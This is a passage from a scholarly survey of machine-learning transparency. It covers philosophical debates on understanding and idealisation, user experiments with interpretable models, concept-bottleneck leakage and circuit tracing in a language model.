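This strongly supports the claim that transparency replaces post-hoc explanations, and for the loan card the claim is nearly right. The manager can work out the answer to any of the questions about inputs in a few seconds. But the description contains all the answers, and knowing more about the card would not tell the manager which comparison the applicant has in mind, so the applicant has to say. The manager can then explain the refusal without learning anything more about the model, so the fact that several answers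 are correct does not show that the manager's understanding is incomplete.

Räz accepts that when a model is too complex to grasp, such as a decision tree with a million leaves, people have to use approximations or ask particular what-if questions.

Some why-questions are about why the lender has this model at all. An applicant may want to know why a short credit history earns only 10 points. Räz's solution is to specify both what someone wants to explain and what they may use to explain it. The card explains the refusal, but explaining the card requires the training procedure and the records of past borrowers. Whether people with short histories are more likely to default, and why, is a question about the world. Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that insight into how a model operates and insight into what it represents are partly independent. A manager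 could understand how every line of the card operates but have very little insight into what the card represents.

### Whether understanding has to be true

The usual objection to treating the two kinds of understanding as one is that understanding-why must be based on truth, while objectual understanding can include some false beliefs. Pritchard supports the first claim with the example of someone who believes that vandals burned down their house, when faulty wiring caused the fire. This person does not understand why the house burned down, however coherent the vandalism story is.

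Elgin (2023) argues in *An Anatomy of Understanding* that objectual understanding cannot consist only of true beliefs, because scientists understand their subjects partly through models and idealisations that distort them.

Páez answers Pritchard with a different example, an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly false, but it would be absurd to say that the engineer therefore cannot understand the collapse. Páez concludes that understanding-why does not always require truth either, so a truth requirement does not distinguish the two kinds of understanding.

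A moderate view that Páez mentions reconciles the two examples. It requires the central claims to be true, but not the others. The homeowner is wrong about the central claim, what caused the fire. The engineer is wrong about physics in general, but the error is negligible at the speeds and masses involved in a bridge, so the claim that a certain beam carried too much weight may still be true.

A subway map works in a similar way. It distorts distances and the positions of tunnels, but it has to show the right lines, stations and intersections. A passenger can rely on it to change trains but may be badly misled if they use it to estimate a walk between two stations. So whether a falsehood matters depends on the question someone wants to answer.

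The same distinction applies to loans. If a model refused an applicant because of a late payment and the lender blames the debt ratio, the applicant, like the homeowner, has the wrong reason. If the lender says that the late payment lowered the score by about 20 points and the exact figure is 19.6, the applicant, like the engineer, has the right reason and a slightly rounded number.

A lender can truthfully report what an opaque network does with an altered application, so Páez's argument that nobody can, even in principle, give a true explanation of an opaque model's output is too strong. A lender with the network's file can also read the parameters it uses, although Páez's later chapter argues that no one can verify them because many different settings would produce equally accurate models. But the lender has no way to turn millions of true statements about parameters into something a person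 can follow.

### Idealisation or rationalisation

Post-hoc models like LIME's linear ones are false in a more serious way than a rounded number. A careful version of the charge that they are mere rationalisations has three premises:

1. The explanation model computes its output differently from the original model.
2. It sometimes gives different outputs.
3. A model that differs from the original in both ways provides no significant understanding of it.

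Defenders accept the first two premises and reject the third. If it were true in general, they argue, it would also rule out much of science. For example, the ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as if they did not interact, and its predictions are only roughly accurate, and only under certain conditions. The more complicated van der Waals equation includes the interactions and is more accurate. Students who learn the ideal gas law still understand something new about how pressure depends on volume and temperature.

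Biologists distort reality even more when they explain why vampire bats share food. A bat that fails to feed at night may receive blood from another that succeeded. To show how this could evolve, biologists model it as a repeated game between two players and assume an infinite, asexual population. No bat population fits these assumptions, but they remove the effects of chance and sexual inheritance, which makes it easier to see that bats that return favours do better in the long run.

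On this view, LIME's distortions have the same benefits. Its linear model is simple enough to read. Zero weights indicate which features made little difference, and using only inputs similar to the original keeps the focus on changes a person might actually make. LIME's developers applied it to a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. The explanations highlighted background snow rather than the animals, which revealed that the classifier was relying on a coincidence in its training pictures.

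A false explanation of the loan card might still help an applicant. The extra rule subtracts 25 points for having both a short history and a high debt ratio. An explanation that omits this rule is false about how the model calculates scores, but it is right about all 27 decisions, because these applicants get at most 10 + 50 + 5 = 65 points even without the deduction, which is too few for approval. The omission is a harmless simplification for someone who wants to understand a refusal. If the lender also used the score to set interest rates or credit limits, the same explanation could be seriously misleading.

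These examples refute the third premise as a general rule, since a model can work differently from its target and make some wrong predictions but still help people understand the target. They do not show that LIME's explanations usually help people in this way. Physicists know that molecules interact and roughly when the gas law stops working, but an applicant who sees that income has no weight in an explanation can't tell whether income is irrelevant, matters only when it changes a lot, or matters in a way that a straight line can't represent. Páez accepts that an approximate model is useful only if people know where it is reliable, and otherwise may mislead them.

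The methods also produce conflicting explanations. For example, LIME and SHAP may select different features as the most important for the same output. Defenders of the idealisation view concede that many current explanations may not be well supported, but they argue that this is a reason to test explanations as scientists test scientific models, not to abandon them. Testing should be easier here than in biology, because a developer can run the original model on as many inputs as necessary, whereas biologists cannot rerun evolution.

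Creel takes an intermediate position. She notes that a medical classifier never builds the short list of symptoms that LIME shows a doctor, but she credits LIME with providing partial functional transparency because the list can reveal strange correlations. A doctor who saw that toe injuries counted towards a diagnosis of myopia would know to investigate. By the definitions used here, LIME does not make the classifier more transparent, but it can still help someone discover something true about it.

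A lender chooses its loan model, whereas physicists cannot choose a gas with simpler molecules and so have to simplify their description of the gas they have. Räz treats idealisation as a drawback that people accept when the full truth is too complicated to grasp, and he agrees with Rudin that readable models are preferable where they predict about as well as opaque ones. The scientific analogy is therefore a good defence of a lender's post-hoc models only when the lender has a good reason to use an opaque model.

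### Relying on a model without understanding it

People rely on many instruments they don't understand. The philosopher Paul Humphreys has argued that when scientists cannot remove a program's opacity, they should give up on transparency and improve the program by trial and error. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) develops this idea into a theory he calls computational reliabilism. Under this theory, a person is justified in believing an output if a reliable system produced it, even without access to the system's inner workings. A system is reliable if it tends to produce true outputs across an appropriate range of cases.

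Durán compares this with trusting a microscope. Its reliability comes from the optical laws behind its design, the skill of the people who use it, and a scientific community that can assess what they report. For algorithms, he proposes three types of evidence. Technical evidence includes validation against real data and low error rates. Scientific evidence includes the sound concepts and theories that experts have built into the system. Social evidence includes other researchers' replication and debate of the results.

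Durán's strongest argument is that transparency does not show whether an output is correct. He says it is circular to justify an output by pointing to the functions that computed it. An officer using the loan card can follow every step to the total of 60 and still have no evidence that the applicant would fail to repay. That evidence has to come from the records of past borrowers. If those records showed that the card predicts poorly, being able to read it would not make its refusals any more justified.

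Durán also doesn't think that accuracy alone shows a model is reliable. In 2016 Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to classify faces as criminal or non-criminal. It scored 0.954 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was not due to overfitting. Durán argues that the network was unreliable anyway, because whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances that cannot be seen in a face. Showing which facial features the network used would explain its classifications but would not justify believing them.

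This example supports Durán's claim that scientific evidence matters as well as accuracy. It also shows that judging reliability requires some knowledge of the system, since critics had to know that the network based its classification on facial features. Several of his own indicators, such as the choice of architecture and the treatment of kludges, require someone to understand the code. Under his theory, the person who uses an output doesn't need to understand the system because other people partly do.

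Páez objects that a good record is not enough when conditions change. A model may have learned patterns that held among past borrowers but will not hold among future ones, and finding out requires at least a local understanding of which patterns it uses. Durán's definition partly addresses this objection, since it requires a tendency to be right across a range of cases and not just a good record. But a lender still has to know that range. An economic downturn could push applicants outside it before enough of them have defaulted to affect the error rate.

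A lender eventually learns whether the applicants it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether those it refused would have. Its records are therefore much better evidence of wrong acceptances than of wrong refusals.

Páez agrees that reliability is enough when the stakes are low. Few people need to know why a website recommended a film. When an output harms someone, however, he argues that past accuracy cannot settle who is responsible, and that someone has to find out why the model produced it. Reliabilism was designed to address whether to believe the output, which is a different question. A lender could be justified in trusting a system that is right 95 times out of 100, and an applicant could still be one of the other five. If the cause is a payment that the bank wrongly recorded as late, someone will have to examine that particular run to find it, because the system's general reliability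 will not reveal it.

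## What people can do with transparent models in experiments

A loan officer who can read the card could notice that the bank wrongly recorded a payment as late, but may never check. Researchers have run experiments on what people do with models they can see. Some measure whether people can work out a model's output, others whether people know what they can and can't learn from a model, and others whether people make better decisions with its help. People often manage one of these but not another.

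### Whether people use a model they can see

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles customers would rent in a given hour, based on the weather, the time and the type of day. Participants could get help from an additive model with one curve for each of six features. About half of them saw the curves, and the rest learned nothing about how the model worked. Everyone knew that its average error was 80 bicycles, and accurate predictions earned a bonus of up to £5. The researchers registered their plan before collecting data.

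Before making 20 predictions, 180 of the participants had to decide whether to rely on the model. Of those who had seen the curves, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who had not. This difference could easily be due to chance. Control over the output had a much larger effect. When participants could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% when they could not adjust the predictions.

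People who had seen the curves had an average error of 108.8 bicycles, compared with 115.9 for the others. This difference was not statistically significant either, but it was in the same direction at all three levels of control. The researchers calculate that reliably detecting such a small effect would take about 1,300 participants, so a small benefit remains possible. Both groups would have done better on average by accepting all of the model's predictions.

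Bohlen and colleagues suggest that people may have looked at the curves without working through them. The curves also describe the whole model, which may be little help to someone who has to judge a particular hour.

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first detects concepts a person can name and then bases its prediction on them, so a user can change a concept and see what happens to the prediction. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, 2026) reports two studies with 705 participants. These models could make people more accurate than they were alone or with a non-interpretable system, but only when people found the task difficult, could easily identify the concepts, and interacted with the model.

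*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) examined how people use this feature. When the model was accurate, nearly 75% of lay participants' changes were to whether a concept was present, and the researchers think participants made them to learn how the model behaved. Experts made fewer changes over time, apparently because they had learned this too. But they reported giving little weight to the model's predictions, so understanding the model better did not lead them to rely on it.

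### Running a model by hand

Simulating a model is a more basic task than deciding when to trust it, but many people fail at it even with small models. Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 participants and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had made a full effort. Each participant received a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network in random order.

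For each model, participants first worked out the output for one input. They followed a flow chart for the tree and filled in a form with multiplications and additions for the other two. The researchers then changed one feature slightly and asked for the new output. Participants could see their earlier calculations but had no blank form for redoing them. Guessing would be right half the time on each question.

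| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Slack and colleagues conclude that people can run decision trees, logistic regressions and neural networks by hand, but can answer what-if questions only about the first two. The 54% accuracy on what-if questions about networks was not significantly better than guessing. Someone can therefore calculate a network's output correctly without knowing what a nearby input would produce. If understanding why a network produced an output requires answering what-if questions, these participants could simulate the network without understanding its output.

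Trees may have done best partly because a flow chart is easier to use than a form full of decimals. Participants using the logistic regression also had to raise a number to a power and divide by the result. The loan card requires neither step, so people would probably do better with it.

Participants took longer as the number of operations increased, and some spent more than half an hour on a neural network. Trees were the only model for which accuracy clearly fell as operations increased. The other two models had a narrower range of operation counts, and some participants may not have understood the forms. The evidence that more operations make people less accurate in general therefore comes mainly from the trees.

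The networks had only three nodes in their hidden layer, and the data were synthetic, with two, three or five features named by letters. The synthetic data prevented participants from using prior knowledge, but also from noticing implausible answers. A loan officer who got 600 points for an applicant would know that something had gone wrong.

### Following good predictions and correcting bad ones

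Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested both simulation and use. In four preregistered experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model had either two or eight features, and only some participants saw its weights. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the models' rounded predictions were the same for nearly all the apartments, so the groups differed mainly in how the researchers presented the model.

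The two-feature model is about as simple as the loan card:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 788 square feet, it predicts $878,000.

In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each of 12 apartments, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who could see the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. Judging by the test statistics, they were ahead of the other groups by about 0.9 standard deviations, a large effect. People who could see all eight weights did worst, even compared with those who saw no weights. Showing people the model therefore helped them simulate it only when the model was small.

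This advantage did not carry over to participants' own estimates. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature model departed from its predictions about as much as people with the hidden eight-feature model (a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations, not significant). Participants would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted the predictions.

The second experiment found the same with prices scaled down to typical US levels. The third measured how far people moved from their first estimate towards the model's prediction:

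weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of 0.5. The researchers again found no significant difference between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one.

The experiments also tested whether people would correct a large mistake, using an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula gives $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which is far too high because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this prediction less than people who could not. The table gives the gap in standard deviations, calculated from the test statistics.

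| Experiment | Participants compared | What was different | How much less people corrected a visible model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 998 | New York prices | 0.19 |
| 2 | 598 | Prices scaled down | 0.34 |
| 3 | 802 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | 0.01 (not significant) |
| 4, no warning | 397 | Two-feature models only | 0.37 |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms | 0.00 (not significant) |

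These effects are small to moderate, but the opposite of what most people would expect from transparency. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute them to information overload, in which people busy with the model's numbers may fail to notice that an apartment is odd. In the third experiment, participants had already considered each apartment on its own, and in the fourth, the warning drew their attention to the problem. For an even stranger apartment in the fourth experiment, the warning reduced the gap from 0.35 to 0.16, and the gap was no longer significant.

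Overload is a plausible explanation for the eight-feature model, but the two-feature formula contains only three numbers. The formula may instead have drawn people's attention to bathrooms and floor area. It has no term for bedrooms, so someone checking the arithmetic has no reason to look at them. A warning would help in either case.

The result also weakens one of Rudin's arguments for transparent models, that people who read a model can see what it leaves out and adjust for it. Participants who saw the formula could also see the number of bedrooms, but they adjusted for it less than participants who never saw the formula.

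The researchers themselves found the model's weakness by reading its weights. They noticed how much weight the model gave to bathrooms and designed apartments to exploit it. Reading a model may therefore help an auditor more than someone making one decision after another. A lender could have an auditor look for weaknesses in the card and ask loan officers to judge each application before they see the points. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest letting people make their own estimate first, warning them about unusual cases, and hiding the model's details until someone asks for them.

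They tested only laypeople, with one kind of model in one domain. An experienced estate agent might have spotted the three bathrooms at once.

### Reading too much into a model

The closest thing to a direct comparison between reading a transparent model and receiving an explanation of it comes from Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They told 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, about models that predict whether a patient is at high risk of a chronic disease. Half of the participants had a logistic regression with seven features and half had a decision tree that used three. Each participant saw four things in random order:

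- the model itself, as a tree diagram or as an equation with a table of weights
- a feature importance chart, which ranks the features by how much the model relies on them overall
- a decision surface, which is a plot of how one patient's prediction changes as two features vary
- a counterfactual for one patient

All four were completely faithful to the model, so any misunderstanding came from the reader. For each, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The information was enough to decide only one of the two.

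| What participants saw | Correct when the information settled the statement | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures follow from the study's regression coefficients. Someone who chose among the three answers at random would be right 33% of the time. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but participants chose it fewer than twice on average.

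People tended to make the same few mistakes. They used the feature importance chart to infer whether a higher value would raise or lower a patient's risk, which the chart does not show. They assumed that the two features mentioned in the decision surface and the counterfactual were the most important. They also tended to assume that the feature in the tree's first question was the most important, which isn't necessarily true because importance as the researchers measured it also depends on the training data.

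The loan card can be misread in the same way. Late payments can change the total more than any other feature, so they would come first in a ranking. But an applicant with under two years of history, no late payments and a high debt ratio gets 65 points and is refused. Anyone who took the ranking as the reason for this refusal would blame the applicant's payment record, which is their only strength.

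In a study by Xuan and colleagues, participants who over-interpreted the feature importance chart or the model itself were more confident than those who recognised the limits of what these showed. Participants recognised the limits less often with the decision tree than with the logistic regression, although they understood the stated information about equally well with both. The researchers conclude that information that seems easy to understand is more likely to mislead.

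The left-hand column is relevant to the claim that transparent models need fewer explanations. The model contains everything needed to draw the decision surface, but people understood much more from the plot. They also rated the model as harder to understand and less sufficiently detailed than the plot, even though it was the most complete of the four formats. The comparison is inexact because each format needed its own questions, some of which may have been easier than others, but it suggests that laypeople benefit from explanations of a transparent model even when they could in principle work out the same facts themselves.

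People may be less likely to over-interpret an explanation if they are told how far it holds. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), researchers gave people either no explanation, feature importance scores, a counterfactual with a single value, or a counterfactual with an interval of values. Compared with no explanation, only the intervals significantly improved both people's understanding of the model and the trust they showed in it. This supports Günther and colleagues' proposal to tell applicants the region in which a counterfactual holds, although the experiment did not test their explanation cards.

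### The same model in a different form

The loan card and the equivalent rule list always give the same decision, but people may still use them differently. In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman gave people the same model either as a score function or as a set of conditions, any one of which was enough for a positive output. People relied more on the score function but made more serious errors with it. When the researchers replaced its whole-number points with decimals, people behaved much as they did with the conditions. The whole numbers may have made the score look simpler than it was, leading people to accept it too readily.

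People also disagree about which form they want. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) showed participants loan and fraud models in four forms, including simple rules and point scores. Nearly everyone could read all of them, with 92% to 100% of answers correctly identifying how a given condition affected the prediction. People who worked in finance or risk preferred a simple directional rule in 57% of assessments and a point score in 29%, while machine learning researchers chose a point score in 72% and the rule in 18%. A developer who picks the form that seems clearest to other developers could easily choose the wrong one for loan officers.

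The best form also depends on the data. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained small neural networks to classify wines and mushrooms, then approximated each network with a linear model and a decision tree. In 27,600 trials, 340 people tried to predict a network's output or to change one feature so that the output would change. Each person had the linear model's weights, the decision tree or both.

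Weights helped most with the wines, whose features had roughly linear effects, and the tree helped most with the mushrooms, whose features did not. People found the tree harder to use from memory than when they could see it, but this was not true of the weights. The advantage of trees in Slack and colleagues' experiment may therefore not hold for other data, or for people who have to remember the model.

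Participants were worse at finding a change that would alter the output than at predicting the output. Finding a change requires reasoning backwards from the desired output, whereas predicting requires following the model forwards. A refused applicant faces the harder task, and may struggle to work out how to reach 80 even if they can check the total of 60.

### Language models in place of human participants

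Experiments with hundreds of people are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use language models instead. In an automated simulatability test, a language model called the simulator receives examples of another model's outputs, with or without explanations, and predicts that model's outputs for new texts. If the explanations raise the simulator's score, researchers count them as useful.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that simulators can score well without using the explanations. One task was to predict which occupation a model would assign to a short biography. A simulator can infer from the biography that the person is a surgeon and predict that the model chose the same occupation.

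To make this strategy less successful, the researchers used test sets in which the model was wrong half the time, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would score 0.5. On several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 with only a description of the task and the names of the classes, without seeing any explanations or model outputs. To score 0.7, a simulator must match at least 40% of the model's errors, which suggests that the same texts are often difficult for both simulators and models.

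Explanations raised the scores only slightly with three of the four simulators, while the fourth showed the reverse pattern. The content of the explanations often made little difference. In a task that involved telling dentists, physicians and surgeons apart, one method described the concept of a dentist with words like "teeth" and "dentistry". Another gave "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against the person being a dentist. Both methods had an average score of 0.712. Explanations helped more on a dataset of easily confused emotions, where simulators had more trouble guessing the answer on their own.

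Researchers had tried to prevent guessing by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0". Poché and colleagues show that an explanation can then score well just by revealing the hidden names. They invented an explanation that consists only of the predicted class's name, so that a simulator learns that Class 0 goes with "surgeon". It scored higher than all the real concept-based methods, although it contains no information about how the model works. They recommend always including such an explanation as a control, testing more of the model's errors, and using several simulators.

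Participants' prior knowledge can also distort experiments. Slack and colleagues avoided this by using synthetic data. In an early study, Bin Rawshan and colleagues called their classes "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about poisonous mushrooms.

Another solution is to test a rule that nobody could guess. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) planted rules in a small decision model, including one that applies only if two trigger words both appear and one that applies if either does. When a text contains both words, Shapley attributions cannot be used to distinguish these two rules, because each word gets half the credit under both, compared with a text that contains neither word.

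A measure of interaction can distinguish cases where both words are necessary from cases where either is enough. It is the effect of both words together minus the effect of each word alone. If the full effect is 1, the measure is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 when both words are necessary and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 when either is enough. Adding the sign of this measure to the attributions raised one simulator's accuracy from 80% to 98% and another's from about 75% to 96%. A third improved only slightly and a fourth not at all, so a researcher who had used only the fourth would have concluded that the extra information was useless.

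## Transparency in large neural networks

In a study by Slack and colleagues, participants often failed to run a neural network by hand even though it had only three hidden nodes. Language and image models have millions or billions of parameters. Yet one common kind of network computes only a weighted sum around almost any given input, and a program can print that sum exactly.

### An exact formula for one input

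Such a network consists of rectified linear units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up together with a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) notes that chaining piecewise linear functions always gives another one. The possible inputs therefore fall into regions, and within each region the network computes

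*f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b*

with weights *w* and a constant *b* that belong to that region.

Suppose the lender replaces the loan card with a network of two units, where *h* is the applicant's credit history in months and *d* is the debt ratio in per cent:

*u*₁ = max(0, *h* − 24)

*u*₂ = max(0, *d* − 40)

score = 70 + *u*₁/2 − *u*₂

An applicant with 12 months of history and a debt ratio of 50% gets 70 + 0 − 10 = 60. For this applicant and anyone similar, the first unit is off and the second is on, so the score is exactly 110 − *d*. An applicant who relied on this formula and cut the debt ratio to 30% would expect 80 points but get only 70, because the second unit switches off at 40%. The formula also gives credit history a weight of zero, although 64 months of history would raise the score to 80.

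These two units have four on-off patterns, and each pattern has its own formula. In a network with two hidden layers, let *D*₁ and *D*₂ be matrices that keep the outputs of the units that are on and erase the rest. Then

*f*(*x*) = *W*₃*D*₂(*W*₂*D*₁(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *b*₂) + *b*₃

and multiplying this out gives *w* = *W*₃*D*₂*W*₂*D*₁*W*₁. The *W* matrices are the same for every input, and only the on-off patterns change.

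The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes a network with one input and four units per layer. As the input rises from 0 to 1, the first layer's output zigzags between 0 and 1 in four straight pieces. The second layer splits each piece into four, making 16, and *L* layers produce 4^*L*. Ten layers, or 40 units, produce 1,048,576 pieces, which is also the number of leaves in a full twenty-level binary decision tree.

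For a network with *n*₀ features and *L* layers of *n* units, *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proves that the largest possible number of regions is at least

⌊*n*/*n*₀⌋^(*n*₀(*L* − 1)) × (sum of the binomial coefficients C(*n*, *j*) for *j* from 0 to *n*₀)

A ReLU network with two input features and three layers of 20 units can divide its input space into 10,000 × 211 = 2,110,000 linear regions. The same 60 units in a single layer can make at most 1,831.

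Real networks probably have far fewer regions than these maximums. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that before training, the average number of regions along a straight line grows only in proportion to the number of units, and its experiments suggest that the count stays far below exponential after training. But the average distance to the nearest boundary shrinks as the number of units grows, so with ten times as many units, a typical formula holds for about a tenth of the distance.

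An exact formula does not make the network locally transparent. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so its formula has 150,528 weights. Nobody could work through them in reasonable time or say what the weight on one pixel's red value means.

Even the short formula 110 − *d* doesn't show how the network arrived at it. The network switched units on and off to get there, and a person who gets *w* and *b* from a program has not followed that step. The weights *w* are the gradient, which is a post-hoc explanation. Günther and colleagues proved that such an explanation can be uninformative to someone who doesn't know which inputs it holds for.

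### Networks with a readable last step

Developers can instead make part of a network readable, such as the part of a concept bottleneck model that calculates the output from the detected concepts. The lender could train a network to read bank statements and report three concepts (length of credit history, number of late payments and debt ratio), then apply the loan card to them. Every applicant would get a decision whose last step is readable, whereas Wang's hybrids give some applicants a readable decision and the rest an opaque one.

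The detectors remain opaque. If one of them reports a late payment, nobody can trace how it reached that result from thousands of transactions. But a loan officer can check the result against the bank statement. If the payment arrived on time, the officer can change the concept to "none" and recalculate, which raises the applicant's score from 60 points to 80.

This correction works only if the last step uses each concept in the sense the officer understands. Detectors often output a score between 0 and 1, and training can cause the exact score to encode other information. Suppose the late-payment detector gives 0.93 to late payers with high incomes and 0.98 to late payers with low incomes. A last step trained on these scores can take income into account even though income is not one of the model's concepts. Researchers call this concept leakage.

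Leakage can make a model more accurate than any model could be using only the true concepts, and *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as this excess accuracy. If the true concepts allow at most 80% and the model reaches 86%, the leakage is six percentage points. Correcting a concept in such a model can lower its accuracy, because replacing a predicted value of 0.93 with 1 erases the hidden information about income.

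A bottleneck without leakage can't predict better than its concepts allow. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that the choice of concepts fundamentally limits the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Concept embedding models are meant to avoid the trade-off by giving each concept a richer representation, but this tends to increase leakage.

*CBM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from November 2026, scores the leakage from concept *i* to the label *y* as

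CTLᵢ = max(0, [*I*(*c*ᵢ, *y*) − *I*(*c*ᵢ*, *y*)] / *H*(*y*))

where *c*ᵢ is the detector's version of the concept and *c*ᵢ* is the true one. *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about the label, and *I* is how much of that uncertainty disappears for someone who knows the concept. Suppose half of all borrowers default, so that *H*(*y*) is 1 bit. A true concept that matches the outcome 75% of the time, with its errors evenly spread, removes 0.19 bits. If the detector's version matches it 90% of the time, it removes 0.53 bits, and the leakage is 0.34.

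*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied this kind of measure, and a similar one for the information concepts contain about each other, to four architectures.

| Architecture | Leakage to the label | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

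These figures come from one training run per architecture, so small differences mean little. They are also averages over concepts, which could hide one concept that leaks badly. The energy-based model has almost no leakage because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so reading its concepts does not show what the prediction is based on.

Some newer designs do better. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes a model that represents how concepts depend on each other, which could in principle create another channel for leakage, but the model showed no sign of leakage in two tests. The first test shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels carried no information about the images. A model that gets its information only from the concepts should then do no better than chance, which is 10% on one image dataset and 1% on the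 other. The second test replaced the detectors' outputs with the true concepts, which should raise accuracy by removing the detectors' mistakes. It did for the new model and two others, including a "hard" bottleneck that rounds each concept to yes or no, but the accuracy of a fourth model, LF-CBM, fell sharply.

None of these tests shows how the detectors work internally. A late-payment detector could be right on every test case because it responds to overdraft fees, and then fail when the bank abolishes those fees.

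### Tracing one prompt through a language model

Language models have no layer of named concepts, so researchers look for concepts in the network's internal activity. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. Individual neurons are a poor place to look because many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept across many neurons.

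In March 2025 Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, published a method for following a model's computation on one prompt. They work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its attention layers move information between tokens, and its multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process the information at each one. The method works as follows:

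1. Train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers using millions of "features". A penalty keeps nearly all of them inactive at any moment, and those that are active often correspond to a recognisable concept.
2. Run the original model on the prompt and hold its attention patterns and scaling factors fixed.
3. Add a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original's, so that the final output matches exactly.
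4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. With the attention patterns and scaling factors fixed, the input to every feature is a plain sum of these contributions.
5. Draw the contributions as arrows and remove the unimportant parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by 20%.
6. Test the resulting account by suppressing features in the original model.

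The drawing is called an attribution graph. Fixing the attention patterns in step 2 gives the language model something like the local linearity that a network of rectified linear units already has.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. The graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that it had used Texas as an intermediate step.

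"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that attribution graphs gave its researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model did.

Some failures come from the fixed attention patterns. Haiku correctly chose option B when a multiple-choice question asked when the Second World War ended. The graph showed that features for tokens that follow "(b)" contributed to this answer, but not how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns as well. Other failures occur when the corrections from step 3, which have no interpretation, dominate. When Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled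 letters, these corrections accounted for almost everything on the scrambled words.

The method can also miss the role of inactive features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are suppressed when it recognises the name of a well-known person. Explaining why it invents an answer may therefore require explaining why these features were inactive, but the graphs include only active features by default.

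The corrections produce the exact match in step 3, so the match is not evidence that a graph is faithful. Without them, the largest transcoder for a small research model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, a set that excluded the easiest ones. The suppression experiments are better evidence. The graphs' predictions of how strongly one feature would affect another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. The simplified model and the original responded fairly similarly one layer after a disturbance, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

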